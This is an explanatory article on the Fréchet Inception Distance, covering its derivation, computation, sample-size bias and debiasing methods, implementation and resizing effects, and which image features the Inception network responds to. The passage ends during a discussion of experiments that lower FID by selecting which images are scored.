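# What the Fréchet Inception Distance measures, and why a low score is hard to explain in terms of features

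## What is the Fréchet Inception Distance and what is it used for?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a score for image generators, which are programs that produce new pictures. To compute it, researchers run a large batch of generated pictures and a large batch of real ones through the same image-recognition network, summarise the network's internal readings on each batch, and measure the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is nominally better, and zero means that the summaries are identical. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score, though the paper is mostly about how to train one family of generators. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) describes FID as arguably the most widely used measure in the field.

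### Judging without an answer key

Evaluators can grade an image classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but an image generator has no single correct output. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a hen, and a good one need not resemble any photograph the evaluators have. They therefore judge the output as a set. They collect thousands of generated images, choose a reference set of real images, and ask whether the two sets could have come from the same source. A generator can fail this test in fidelity, when individual images look wrong, or in diversity, when the images look right but leave out much of the real variety, for example by all showing the same hen.

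Statisticians usually compare models by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to real data it has not seen. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, point out that this often fails for image generators because many supply samples but no probabilities. The standard example is generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. Heusel and colleagues add that even when a likelihood is available, it depends heavily on assumptions about noise, and a few samples can dominate it.

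The obvious alternative is to ask people to judge the images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, paid online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. When workers were shown their mistakes, they got better at spotting flaws, so the same generators scored much worse. The team therefore used an existing model to evaluate the images automatically.

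### The borrowed classifier

That judge was a classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of categories, such as "hen". It had learned its categories from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines that people labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the whole collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014. In work on generators, however, "ImageNet" usually means the part used in the annual ImageNet competition, about 1.2 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels.

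FID uses a classifier called Inception-v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) designed for that competition in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. The network passes a 299 by 299 pixel image through a long series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These numbers are called feature activations. As an invented example, one activation might be high for pictures with stripes and near zero for plain ones. Towards the end, the network has an 8 by 8 grid of positions with 2,048 activations at each. A pooling layer then merges the 64 positions into 2,048 numbers for the whole image, so a striped patch counts in much the same way wherever it appears. FID is calculated from these 2,048 numbers, which are called the pooling-layer features.

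To classify an image, the network's final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of the 2,048 features, one for each category. Each sum is a logit, a raw score that a standard formula (the softmax) converts into a probability. If "hen" and "cock" were the only categories, with logits of 5 and 2, the probability of "hen" would be about 95 percent. With all 1,000 categories, and evaluated once per photograph, the network's top answer was wrong 21.2 percent of the time.

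### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues worked with the probabilities at the very end of an Inception network. They reasoned that a good generated image should contain a recognisable object, so the probabilities for that image should pile up on few labels. A good set should also be varied, so the labels should spread widely across the set. In symbols, where *p(y|x)* stands for the label probabilities for image *x* and *p(y)* for their average over all generated images, the Inception Score is

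exp( average over *x* of KL( *p(y|x)* ‖ *p(y)* ) ),

with KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another. Higher is better. The scale is easiest to read as an effective number of categories. A generator that produces only unmistakable hens scores 1, one that produces four kinds of object equally often and without ambiguity scores 4, and with 1,000 labels the ceiling is 1,000. Salimans and colleagues found that the score agreed well with human judgement, provided that the sample was large, around 50,000 images.

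This formula doesn't use real images. A generator that repeated one clear picture for each of the 1,000 categories would get the highest possible score, despite having almost no variety within each category. Barratt and Sharma give a toy example in which the real data doesn't get the best score. The real data are points on a line, drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and 1. The classifier gives uncertain predictions for points near the middle, so a generator scores best by placing its points as far out as possible on both sides. Even points spread evenly between −100 and 100 score higher than the real distribution.

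They then did the same thing with pictures. They started with images from an ordinary GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They changed the pixels of each image step by step to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen label, moving to the next label for the next image. The resulting images looked no more natural than before but scored 900.15, while the real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10.

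### Where FID came from

Heusel and colleagues named the missing comparison with real images as the drawback they wanted to fix. They start from the fact that two probability distributions are the same if and only if the averages of enough different functions agree under both. For example, a die that lands only on 3 and 4 has the same average roll as a fair die, 3.5, but its average squared roll is 12.5 rather than about 15.2, which distinguishes the two dice. The averages of the values, their squares and products, their cubes and so on are called the moments of a distribution.

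Heusel and colleagues compute moments on the activations of an Inception network's last pooling layer to get what they call "vision-relevant features", though one could in principle use raw pixels. They keep only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance, "for practical reasons". They don't explain those reasons, but they probably have to do with how quickly the number of values grows. For 2,048 features, there are 2,048 means, about 2.1 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix, and about 1.4 billion third moments.

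If one feature tracked grass and another tracked dogs, the mean would measure the average strength of each over the set of images. The covariance would measure how much each varies from image to image and whether the two rise and fall together, as they would if most of the dogs were on lawns.

To compute a distance from two means and two covariances, Heusel and colleagues treated each set of features as a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and covariance, even in 2,048 dimensions. They justified this choice by noting that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, meaning that it assumes the least further structure. This is reasonable when only the mean and covariance are known, but it isn't evidence that the features of real photographs follow a Gaussian. The opening argument also required the distributions to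 agree on *enough* functions, so it no longer applies when only the first two moments are compared. Equal distributions have an FID of zero, but so do different distributions whose features have the same mean and covariance.

The distance between the two Gaussians has a closed formula, which adds a term for the difference between their means to a term for the difference between their covariances. It is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who studied a distance between probability distributions in 1957. Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* that this is different from the better-known Fréchet distance between curves, which dates back to Fréchet's 1906 thesis.

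### The first test

To check the new score, Heusel and colleagues took CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed the reference mean and covariance from the full collection, drew 50,000 of the same photographs at random, and spoiled them in six ways, each at three increasing strengths:

- blending in random noise, up to 75 percent of the image;
- blurring;
- covering parts of each picture with five black rectangles;
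- twisting the picture into a swirl;
- turning up to 30 percent of the pixels black or white ("salt and pepper");
- replacing up to 75 percent of the faces with ImageNet pictures.

FID rose at every step in all six series. The Inception Score, converted into a distance so that it should also rise, fluctuated, stayed flat, or in the worst case fell. The ImageNet series shows why one would expect the Inception Score to have problems. Replacing faces with buses and spaniels makes the set less like CelebA, but it also adds variety and recognisable objects, which are what the Inception Score measures.

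The experiment fairly demonstrated that FID fixes the defect it was meant to fix, but the test was easy. It used crude distortions of one set of photographs, and each series varied only one kind of distortion. FID's steady rise within a series doesn't show how much blur is as bad as a given amount of swirl, and two real generators typically differ in many ways at once. Heusel and colleagues also describe the result as consistent with human judgement, but they ordered the images by the strength of the distortion they had applied, not by people's ratings.

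### How researchers use it now

FID is most visibly used to rank image generators. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the usual protocol compares 50,000 generated images with the statistics of the full training set. A table in *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) lists published scores of this kind, with 1.29 for W-Flow, 1.32 for FACM, 1.51 for DMF, 1.54 for the Drifting Model, 1.63 for TBSM and 1.95 for α-Flow. Five of the six are lower than the 1.68 that real ImageNet validation photographs get in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), an oddity that a later section discusses. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) call FID the "de facto arbiter of image generation" and remark that a shift of half a unit reorders the leaderboard. The top five models in the table above are all within half a unit of each other.

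Gaps this small may be due to chance. Dufour and colleagues trained the same model 25 times, changing only the random seeds, and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the model changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model, but most papers report only one training run. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any difference below about 1.3 percent as inconclusive. If that threshold also applies to the models above, the 2 percent difference between W-Flow and FACM only slightly exceeds it.

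Researchers also use FID to choose which version of a model to report. Training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at successive stages. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) followed what it described as the standard convention, scoring every checkpoint on 50,000 images and reporting the one with the lowest FID. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, that was the checkpoint at 160,000 steps. By 400,000 steps, FID had risen from about 2.6 to 3.87 while the Inception Score was still improving, so selecting by Inception Score would have led to a different checkpoint. Heusel and colleagues, who introduced FID, already used it to set learning rates and decide when to stop training.

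The third use is tuning the sampler, the procedure that generates images from a trained model. Most current generators are diffusion models or descendants of them, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Someone must choose the number and spacing of those steps. *Optimize Your Sampling* (Zhang, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of generating images, scoring them with a measure such as FID, adjusting the settings and repeating. Earlier grid searches needed 50,000 images for every combination of settings. For models that work from a text prompt, Zhang and colleagues tuned on a score of human preference instead, because FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt.

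One setting matters more than most. Guidance pushes each image harder towards the category requested, which usually makes the images more typical and less varied. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) includes a sweep of this setting for one partly trained model, from which these rows come:

| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
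|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (none) | 3.06 | 184.4 |
| 1.10 | 1.86 | 222.3 |
| 1.16 | 1.65 | 250.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.02 | 282.2 |
| 1.50 | 4.94 | 342.6 |

The network is the same in every row, but changing the guidance scale nearly halves its FID and then triples it, a range far wider than the gaps between rival models in the ranking. Searching for the best guidance scale had an even larger effect on the 25 networks of Dufour and colleagues, lowering their average FID from 34.74 to 7.42. A published FID is therefore often the lowest value found in a search, and it reflects the effort put into that search as well as the model. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) describes FID as a benchmark target that shapes how researchers develop models, as well as a way of reporting on them.

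### Three reductions

Computing the score from the images discards a great deal of information. Wu attributes this loss to an externally fixed feature extractor, a summary by Gaussian moments, and the compression of fidelity and diversity into a single number. The following sections discuss these three reductions in turn.

Inception-v3 reduces the 268,203 numbers in a colour image at its input size to 2,048 features. Which differences between images these features preserve depends on what the network learned while training to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

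The features of 50,000 images amount to about 102 million numbers. FID reduces these to a mean and covariance totaling about 2.1 million numbers, from which no individual image can be recovered. FID is defined for a set of images, not for a single image.

The Fréchet Inception Distance reduces two means and two covariances to a single number, which measures the size of a discrepancy but not its kind. Vashist and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary generators. One covers all the real data but also produces many samples that resemble nothing real. The other produces only realistic samples but misses much of the real data. Both score worse than a good generator would, and neither score shows which fault its generator has.

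## How is the number computed?

To compute an FID, an evaluator first reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance. The steps are the same for the generated images and the reference set:

1. Resize each image to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
2. Run the image through the network to get its 2,048 pooling-layer features, each an average over the 8 by 8 grid of positions.
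3. Average each feature over all the images in the set. These 2,048 averages make up the mean vector, μ.
4. For each pair of features, multiply the amounts by which the two differ from their means in an image, and average these products over the set. The results fill the covariance matrix, Σ, a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which is the square of the standard deviation.

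The reference statistics stay the same from one generator to the next, so researchers often compute them once and share the file.

The last step is to put the two means and two covariances into a formula. With 1 for the real images and 2 for the generated ones, it is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

The first term is the sum, over all 2,048 features, of the squared difference between the two means. In the second term, Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so the trace of Σ₁ is the total variance of the real images' features. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, which is easiest to understand after the single-feature case.

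The result is a squared distance, which Heusel and colleagues wrote as *d*². An FID of 8 therefore means two sets are twice as far apart as an FID of 2 does. The same calculation works with any encoder, meaning any fixed network that turns images into features, and the general name for the result is the Fréchet distance. Scores from different encoders are not comparable because the result depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten would make every score a hundred times as large.

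### The cheapest way to move one distribution onto another

The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians. There are many ways to move the points of one distribution so that they end up distributed exactly like the other. For each way, we can average the squared distances that the points move. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average.

Wu reproduces Fréchet's algebra for a single feature. Suppose that the feature has mean *a* and standard deviation *s* on the real images, and mean *b* and standard deviation *t* on the generated ones. The average cost is then

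(*a* − *b*)² + *s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*,

where *r* is the correlation between the starting points and their destinations. Only *r* depends on how one assigns the destinations, so the cheapest assignment is the one with the highest correlation. Between two bell curves, *r* can reach 1. One only has to keep the values in order, sending the lowest to the lowest and the highest to the highest. The cost then simplifies to

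(*a* − *b*)² + (*s* − *t*)²,

the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on real images, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 on generated ones. The squared distance is (5 − 7)² + (3 − 2)² = 4 + 1 = 5. The assignment with the smallest average squared change moves 5 to 7, 8 to 9 and 2 to 5, so a value one standard deviation above the old mean ends up one standard deviation above the new one. Assigning destinations at random would make *r* zero and raise the average squared change to 4 + 9 + 4 = 17.

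The general formula gives the same answer. With one feature, each covariance matrix is a single number, the variance, so the second term is 9 + 4 − 2√(9 × 4) = 1.

If all 2,048 features varied independently in both sets, the FID would be the sum of 2,048 such results. Real features are correlated, so the formula includes a matrix square root, which is the matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives the original when multiplied by itself. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in the directions that it does not turn.) Taking the square root of each entry separately doesn't usually give this matrix. But the formula uses only the trace of the root, which is the sum of the square roots of the original matrix's eigenvalues.

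Suppose again that one feature tracks grass and another tracks dogs, and that each has the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets. In the real photographs most of the dogs are on lawns, and the correlation between the features is 0.8. In the generated images most of the dogs are indoors, and the correlation is −0.8. Comparing the sets one feature at a time would show no difference. However, the product Σ₁Σ₂ has two eigenvalues of 0.36, whose square roots are 0.6, so the second term is 2 + 2 − 2 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.6. If the covariances were equal, the root would be the covariance matrix itself and the term would be zero. With many features, an explicit rule still determines where each point should move, and a later section uses that rule to trace the distance to particular directions.

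Fréchet's 1957 paper covered only the one-dimensional case. In 1982, Dowson and Landau extended it to Gaussians of any dimension and called the result the Fréchet distance. Heusel and colleagues kept that name, though Wu says naming the score after Wasserstein would have been just as natural.

The distinct entries of the covariance matrix make up 2,098,176 of the 2,100,224 numbers that summarise each set of images, and an evaluator has to estimate them all from a limited number of images.

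### Why fewer images give a higher score

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured how much the number of images matters. They used a GAN called StyleGAN2, with one version trained on FFHQ, a collection of photographs of faces from Flickr, and another on LSUN Cat, a collection of photographs of cats. They changed nothing about the generators between the rows of this table:

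| Images compared | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real, 5,000 generated | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 real, 10,000 generated | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 real, 50,000 generated | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| all real, 50,000 generated | 5.14 | 7.83 |

Each figure is the average of ten evaluations with different random seeds. For the faces, the standard deviation of the ten results was never more than 0.06. The score from 5,000 images is therefore too high by nearly the same amount every time, and averaging repeated evaluations would not remove this error, which statisticians call a bias.

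The means show most simply where it comes from. Two random samples of real photographs have slightly different average features. Some of the differences are positive and some negative, but squaring makes them all positive, so even a perfect generator would score above zero. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the general argument. Errors in a sample average cancel out over many samples, but the squares of the errors do not. Because FID is a curved function of the averages, some of the squared error remains in the expected score, which is

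FID∞ + *K*/*N* + smaller terms.

Here *N* is the number of generated images, FID∞ is the score with unlimited images, and *K* is a constant that depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth treat the reference set as fixed.

The covariances are a much larger problem than the means. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 2,048 images or fewer the estimated covariance matrix is rank-deficient, so the sample does not vary at all in some directions of feature space, even if the generator's output does. With more images, the sample may vary in every direction, but it still overstates the variance in some directions and understates it in others.

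Suppose that the 2,048 features are independent, each with a variance of 1, that the reference statistics are exact, and that the generator is perfect, so its true FID is zero. With 50,000 generated images, errors in the means add about 0.04 (2,048/50,000) to the expected score, and errors in the covariances add about 21. The covariance figure comes from an expansion in Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, whose leading term in this case is *d*(*d* + 1)/4*n* for *d* features and *n* images. Doubling the number of features would double the error from the means but quadruple the error from the covariances. The bias with actual Inception features is much smaller than 21, presumably because most of them vary less and many vary together.

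Berthet and colleagues tested how many images an evaluator needs by checking whether a sample of real ImageNet images, at 64 by 64 pixels, scored closer to a second real sample than to images from a diffusion model. FID needed more than 10,000 images per sample to separate the two cases reliably, while their own measure, MIND, needed about 5,000. MIND chooses random directions in feature space, sorts the real and generated values along each, matches them in order as in the one-dimensional case above, and averages the squared differences. This avoids estimating a covariance matrix.

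### Correcting for the number of images

To guard against this bias, researchers usually score every model on the same number of images, normally 50,000. This isn't enough, because the bias differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth found that *K* varies a good deal. They trained two GANs with identical architectures and plotted the FID of each against 1/*N*. The lines crossed, so which GAN scored better depended on the sample size. Chen and colleagues cite another example by Bińkowski and colleagues, who constructed 2,048-dimensional Gaussians that FID consistently ranks in the wrong order with 50,000 samples.

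Chong and Forsyth use the fact that these plots are almost straight lines. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, fit a line to the scores, and extend it to 1/*N* = 0 to estimate FID∞. When they used 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000, the predictions closely matched the actual scores. For the StyleGAN2 faces, a line through the scores at 10,000 and 50,000 images reaches about 4.55 at 1/*N* = 0. Roughly 0.75 of the reported 5.30 would then be bias, in this case from both the real and the generated samples.

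Until recently nobody had proved how well this extrapolation works, or whether a better method exists. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues answered both questions for features that follow a Gaussian exactly. They assume that the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance and has *n* samples from the generator. They also limit the scale of the features, since otherwise the error could be arbitrarily large. Their bounds, without constant factors, are:

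| Method | Error with *d* features and *n* images | Images needed for a fixed error | For *d* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard FID | √(*d*/*n*) + *d*²/*n* | *d*² | 4.2 million |
| FID∞ | √(*d*/*n*) + *d*³/*n*² | *d*^(3/2) | 93,000 |
| VALE, second order | √(*d*/*n*) + *d*⁴/*n*³ | *d*^(4/3) | 26,000 |
| RTD | √(*d*/*n*) | *d* | 2,048 |

The last column omits constants, so it shows only how steeply the requirements differ, not how many images to generate. The term √(*d*/*n*) appears in every row, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do better. Any method needs on the order of *d*/ε² images to get the error down to ε, and RTD needs no more than that. The second term in the other rows comes from bias.

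VALE (Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation) extends Chong and Forsyth's idea. The simplest extrapolation computes one FID on a third of the images and another on the remaining two thirds, then doubles the second score and subtracts the first. This cancels the *K*/*N* term for any *K*. VALE combines scores at more sample sizes to also cancel the next terms, using weights chosen to keep the random error small.

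RTD (Relative Taylor Debiasing) instead relies on multiplying independent estimates. Squaring a noisy measurement of a quantity gives a result that is, on average, higher than the quantity's true square. Multiplying two independent measurements avoids this bias because their errors are unrelated. Chen and colleagues write the error in the covariance term as a series of products and estimate the factors of each product from separate batches of images. They discovered this strategy in conversations with a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro.

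They then tried the methods on seven ImageNet generators, whose features need not be Gaussian. The true distances are unknown, so they used RTD on 300,000 images per generator as a stand-in. These are the average errors with Inception features:

| Method | Error with 10,000 images | Error with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE, second order | 0.14 | 0.11 |
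| RTD | 101.59 | 0.08 |

At 50,000 images, RTD had the lowest error with all three stand-ins Chen and colleagues tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on RTD also supplying the stand-in. At 10,000 images it fails completely, despite having the best theoretical guarantee. They therefore recommend RTD for the usual 50,000 images and second-order VALE for 10,000. All the corrections take two seconds or less, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the images.

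An error of 0.63 would account for between a third and a half of each of the six ImageNet scores listed in the previous section, which run from 1.29 to 1.95. It would probably not change their order much, because the error was nearly the same for all seven generators that Chen and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Chong and Forsyth conclude that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable, which seems too strong for good ImageNet models scored on 50,000 images. Differences in bias could still matter for models as close as W-Flow and FACM, which are 0.03 apart.

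Another option is to replace the Fréchet distance with one that has an unbiased estimator, such as the Kernel Inception Distance, which a later section describes.

### Effects of software and resizing

The FID also depends on the software used to compute it, however many images are scored. Programming frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch supply their own copies of Inception-v3, with the same architecture but different learned weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 face generator with both and got an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow network and 3.69 with the PyTorch one. For cats, the scores were 8.25 and 6.64. A researcher who compared a new model's PyTorch score with a rival's published TensorFlow score could report a large improvement where there was none. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that only the official TensorFlow network gives comparable results.

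Resizing, the first step of the procedure, has effects of a similar size. When a program shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 299 pixels across, each new pixel replaces a patch of nearly 12 old ones. A good method averages over the whole patch, which gets larger the more the image shrinks. A method that uses a small, fixed number of old pixels skips many of the others. Fine detail such as hair then turns into jagged patterns that were not in the photograph, which is called aliasing.

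*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the common TensorFlow and PyTorch implementations of FID had this fault, but the image library PIL did not. In the table below, "bilinear" and "bicubic" are two standard ways of weighting the old pixels, and "nearest" copies a single old pixel without averaging. For the first column of scores, both sets contain the same real FFHQ faces, one resized with PIL's bicubic method and the other with the method named in the row. The remaining columns compare real faces with faces generated by StyleGAN2.

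| Resizing method | Same real faces, resized two ways | StyleGAN2 by this method, real faces by PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 and real faces both by this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

When one copy of a set of photographs is resized with PIL's bicubic method and another with PyTorch's bilinear method, the FID between the two copies is 4.36. That is higher than the FID between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones when both are resized the same way (2.98). If one group shares its reference statistics and another resizes its generated images with a different library, the FID of the same generator can rise from 2.98 to 7.45, as the middle column shows.

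Resizing both sets of images with the same method removes most of the discrepancy, but the poor methods then give slightly lower scores. Parmar and colleagues infer that careful resizing makes FID more sensitive to real differences because it preserves more of the original image. The gap was wider on MetFaces, a smaller collection of faces, where FID was 65.32 with PIL bicubic and 57.46 with PyTorch bilinear.

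Aliasing only occurs when images shrink. The usual ImageNet models produce pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which the FID software enlarges, so that step causes no aliasing. It can still occur earlier, when researchers shrink the training photographs. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces reduced from 1,024 to 256 pixels by different methods, then used PIL bicubic resizing throughout the scoring. The models trained on PIL's cleaner images scored worst, with an average FID of 6.21, against 5.13 for PyTorch's bilinear method and 4.82 for nearest. Perhaps this is because finer detail is harder to imitate.

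The file format also affects FID. Rounding a generator's output to the whole numbers that an image file stores changes FID by less than 0.01, but saving the image as a JPEG, which discards some detail, can change it far more. Parmar and colleagues saved real 256-pixel faces as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in PIL, and compared them with lossless copies. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21.

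JPEG compression can even improve a score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on LSUN Church, a collection of church photographs that were already JPEGs of quality 75. The generator's images had an FID of 4.00 as lossless files and 3.48, or 13 percent lower, after compression at quality 87. The generator had learned only some of the traces that compression leaves in a photograph, and compressing its images added more.

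These choices can also affect which model looks best. Parmar and colleagues scored successive checkpoints of a model that turns horses into zebras, and several versions of StyleGAN2 trained on 2,000 faces. In both cases the ranking depended on the resizing method, so a researcher could select a different checkpoint or training method by switching libraries. Parmar and colleagues recommend storing new datasets as lossless files and resizing with a method that adjusts to the amount of shrinking. They also released clean-fid, a program that standardizes these steps and includes reference statistics for common datasets. Scores computed with it can be compared with one another, but not with older scores from a different procedure.

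## Which parts of an image does the Inception network respond to?

Inception-v3 was trained only to predict ImageNet labels. This training encouraged features that help tell dog breeds apart, but not features that detect a crooked human mouth, because no ImageNet label depends on one. In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues investigated how much this affects FID. They suspected that the features are so closely tied to the labels that FID largely compares which ImageNet objects the classifier detects in the two sets of images.

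### One step from the labels

The final layer computes the logits directly from the pooling-layer features, as weighted sums. (*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) uses this layer's weights to name feature directions, as a later section explains.) The features could still hold information that doesn't affect the labels. There are about twice as many features as logits, so the features can change in roughly a thousand independent directions without changing any logit.

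To see whether this extra room matters, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on both the features and the logits for successive snapshots of StyleGAN2 during training. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated. This is weak evidence by itself, since nearly any two measures of image quality would fall together as a generator learns. The selection experiments described below are a better test.

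Pooling discards where each feature occurs in the image, which may matter too. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that the feature spaces known to match human perception have about six million numbers per image, partly because they record these positions. It isn't clear how FID could do the same, because estimating a covariance matrix for that many numbers would take an unrealistic number of images.

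A classifier can learn to recognize the ImageNet categories almost as well without human faces, although many of the images contain them. Only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). But in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found at least one face in 17 percent of the images, and in 59 percent of those in the clothing categories. They then trained and tested a range of classifiers on copies of ImageNet with the faces blurred or covered, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

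### Texture, shape and single objects

Another reason for doubt is that ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture, even when they have labels for those objects. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9 percent confidence, and its next two labels were a lemur and a black swan. People tend to classify such pictures by shape. The same network learned to rely on shape when its training images had misleading textures, so the bias came from the training data, not the network's design.

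Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cited this finding as settled, but later work disputes it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed pictures were unfair. The "texture" included pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the image than the shape had. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy ResNet-50 kept:

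| Change to the image | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Smoothing away texture | 80% |
| Cutting the image into 9 squares and shuffling them | 83% |
| Cutting the image into 36 squares and shuffling them | 28% |

They conclude that these classifiers rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The comparison is not quite even, because by their own measures this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Both studies still suggest that the overall arrangement of an image matters less to these classifiers than its local details. If this also holds for Inception-v3, which Burgert and colleagues did not test, FID may be lower than it should be for a generator that draws convincing parts but puts them together badly.

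ImageNet also gives each image a single label, even when the image shows several objects. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite van Steenkiste and colleagues (2020), who found that FID reflects only one object in images with several prominent ones. Van Steenkiste and colleagues attributed this to the classifier being trained on single objects.

### Mapping the sensitivity of FID

These arguments show what the network could ignore. To find out what FID actually responds to, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture behind a classifier's decision. FID has no value for a single image, so they computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of 49,999 generated images and then added one more. If the new image has features *f*, and *N* is 50,000, the updated statistics are

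μ′ = ((*N* − 1)/*N*) μ + *f*/*N*,

Σ′ = ((*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)) Σ + (1/*N*)(*f* − μ)(*f* − μ)ᵀ.

They computed FID from these and differentiated it with respect to the new image's activations just before pooling, where each of the 2,048 features still has a value at each of 64 positions. Each derivative measures how much FID would change if one activation changed slightly. To get a weight for each feature, they squared its derivatives and averaged the squares over the 64 positions. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the activations at each position, enlarged to the size of the image.

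Because pooling is a plain average, each feature has the same derivative at all 64 positions. The heatmap therefore shows where the features that most affect FID are active. It does not show whether a region raises or lowers the score, because squaring removes the sign.

For portraits generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the bright regions of the heatmaps lay mostly outside the face. They coincided with the object the classifier ranked first, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard, although the heatmap calculation does not use the classifier's rankings. The average over 50,000 generated portraits showed the same pattern. ImageNet has no "face" or "person" category, so the network can only label a portrait as something else. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting labels fringe classes.

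The heatmaps for generated cats were better centred on the animal, as expected from a classifier with several cat categories. They still highlighted parts of the background, including a washbasin.

An 8 by 8 heatmap is coarse, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked it by adding random noise to half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise covered the half that the heatmap marked as important. This suggests that FID is sensitive to faces, but less so than to their surroundings.

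### Lowering FID by selecting images

If FID depends on fringe classes, matching the number of seat belts in the real images should improve it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried to do this without improving the pictures. They use the term perceptual null space for changes that alter FID without perceptibly altering the results. In all the following tests, they kept the generator the same and changed only which of its images they scored.

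*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* first matches generated images to real ones by the classifier's top class. It counts how many of 50,000 real images fall into each class, then draws generated images at random and discards any whose class is already full. If the classifier labels 2,000 real portraits "bow tie", for example, the final set contains 2,000 generated portraits with that label. On FFHQ, this matching cut FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

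The second method used all 2,048 features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each a weight *w*. They then adjusted the weights step by step to minimise the FID between the real images and the weighted candidates, whose mean is

μ(*w*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

with the covariance weighted in the same way. Finally they drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities and allowing repeats. FID on FFHQ fell to 1.78, a 66 percent reduction. Results were similar for StyleGAN2 models trained on four other collections, though the dog test used only a tenth as many candidates:

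| Images | FID, random selection | FID, top class matched | FID, selected by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 |
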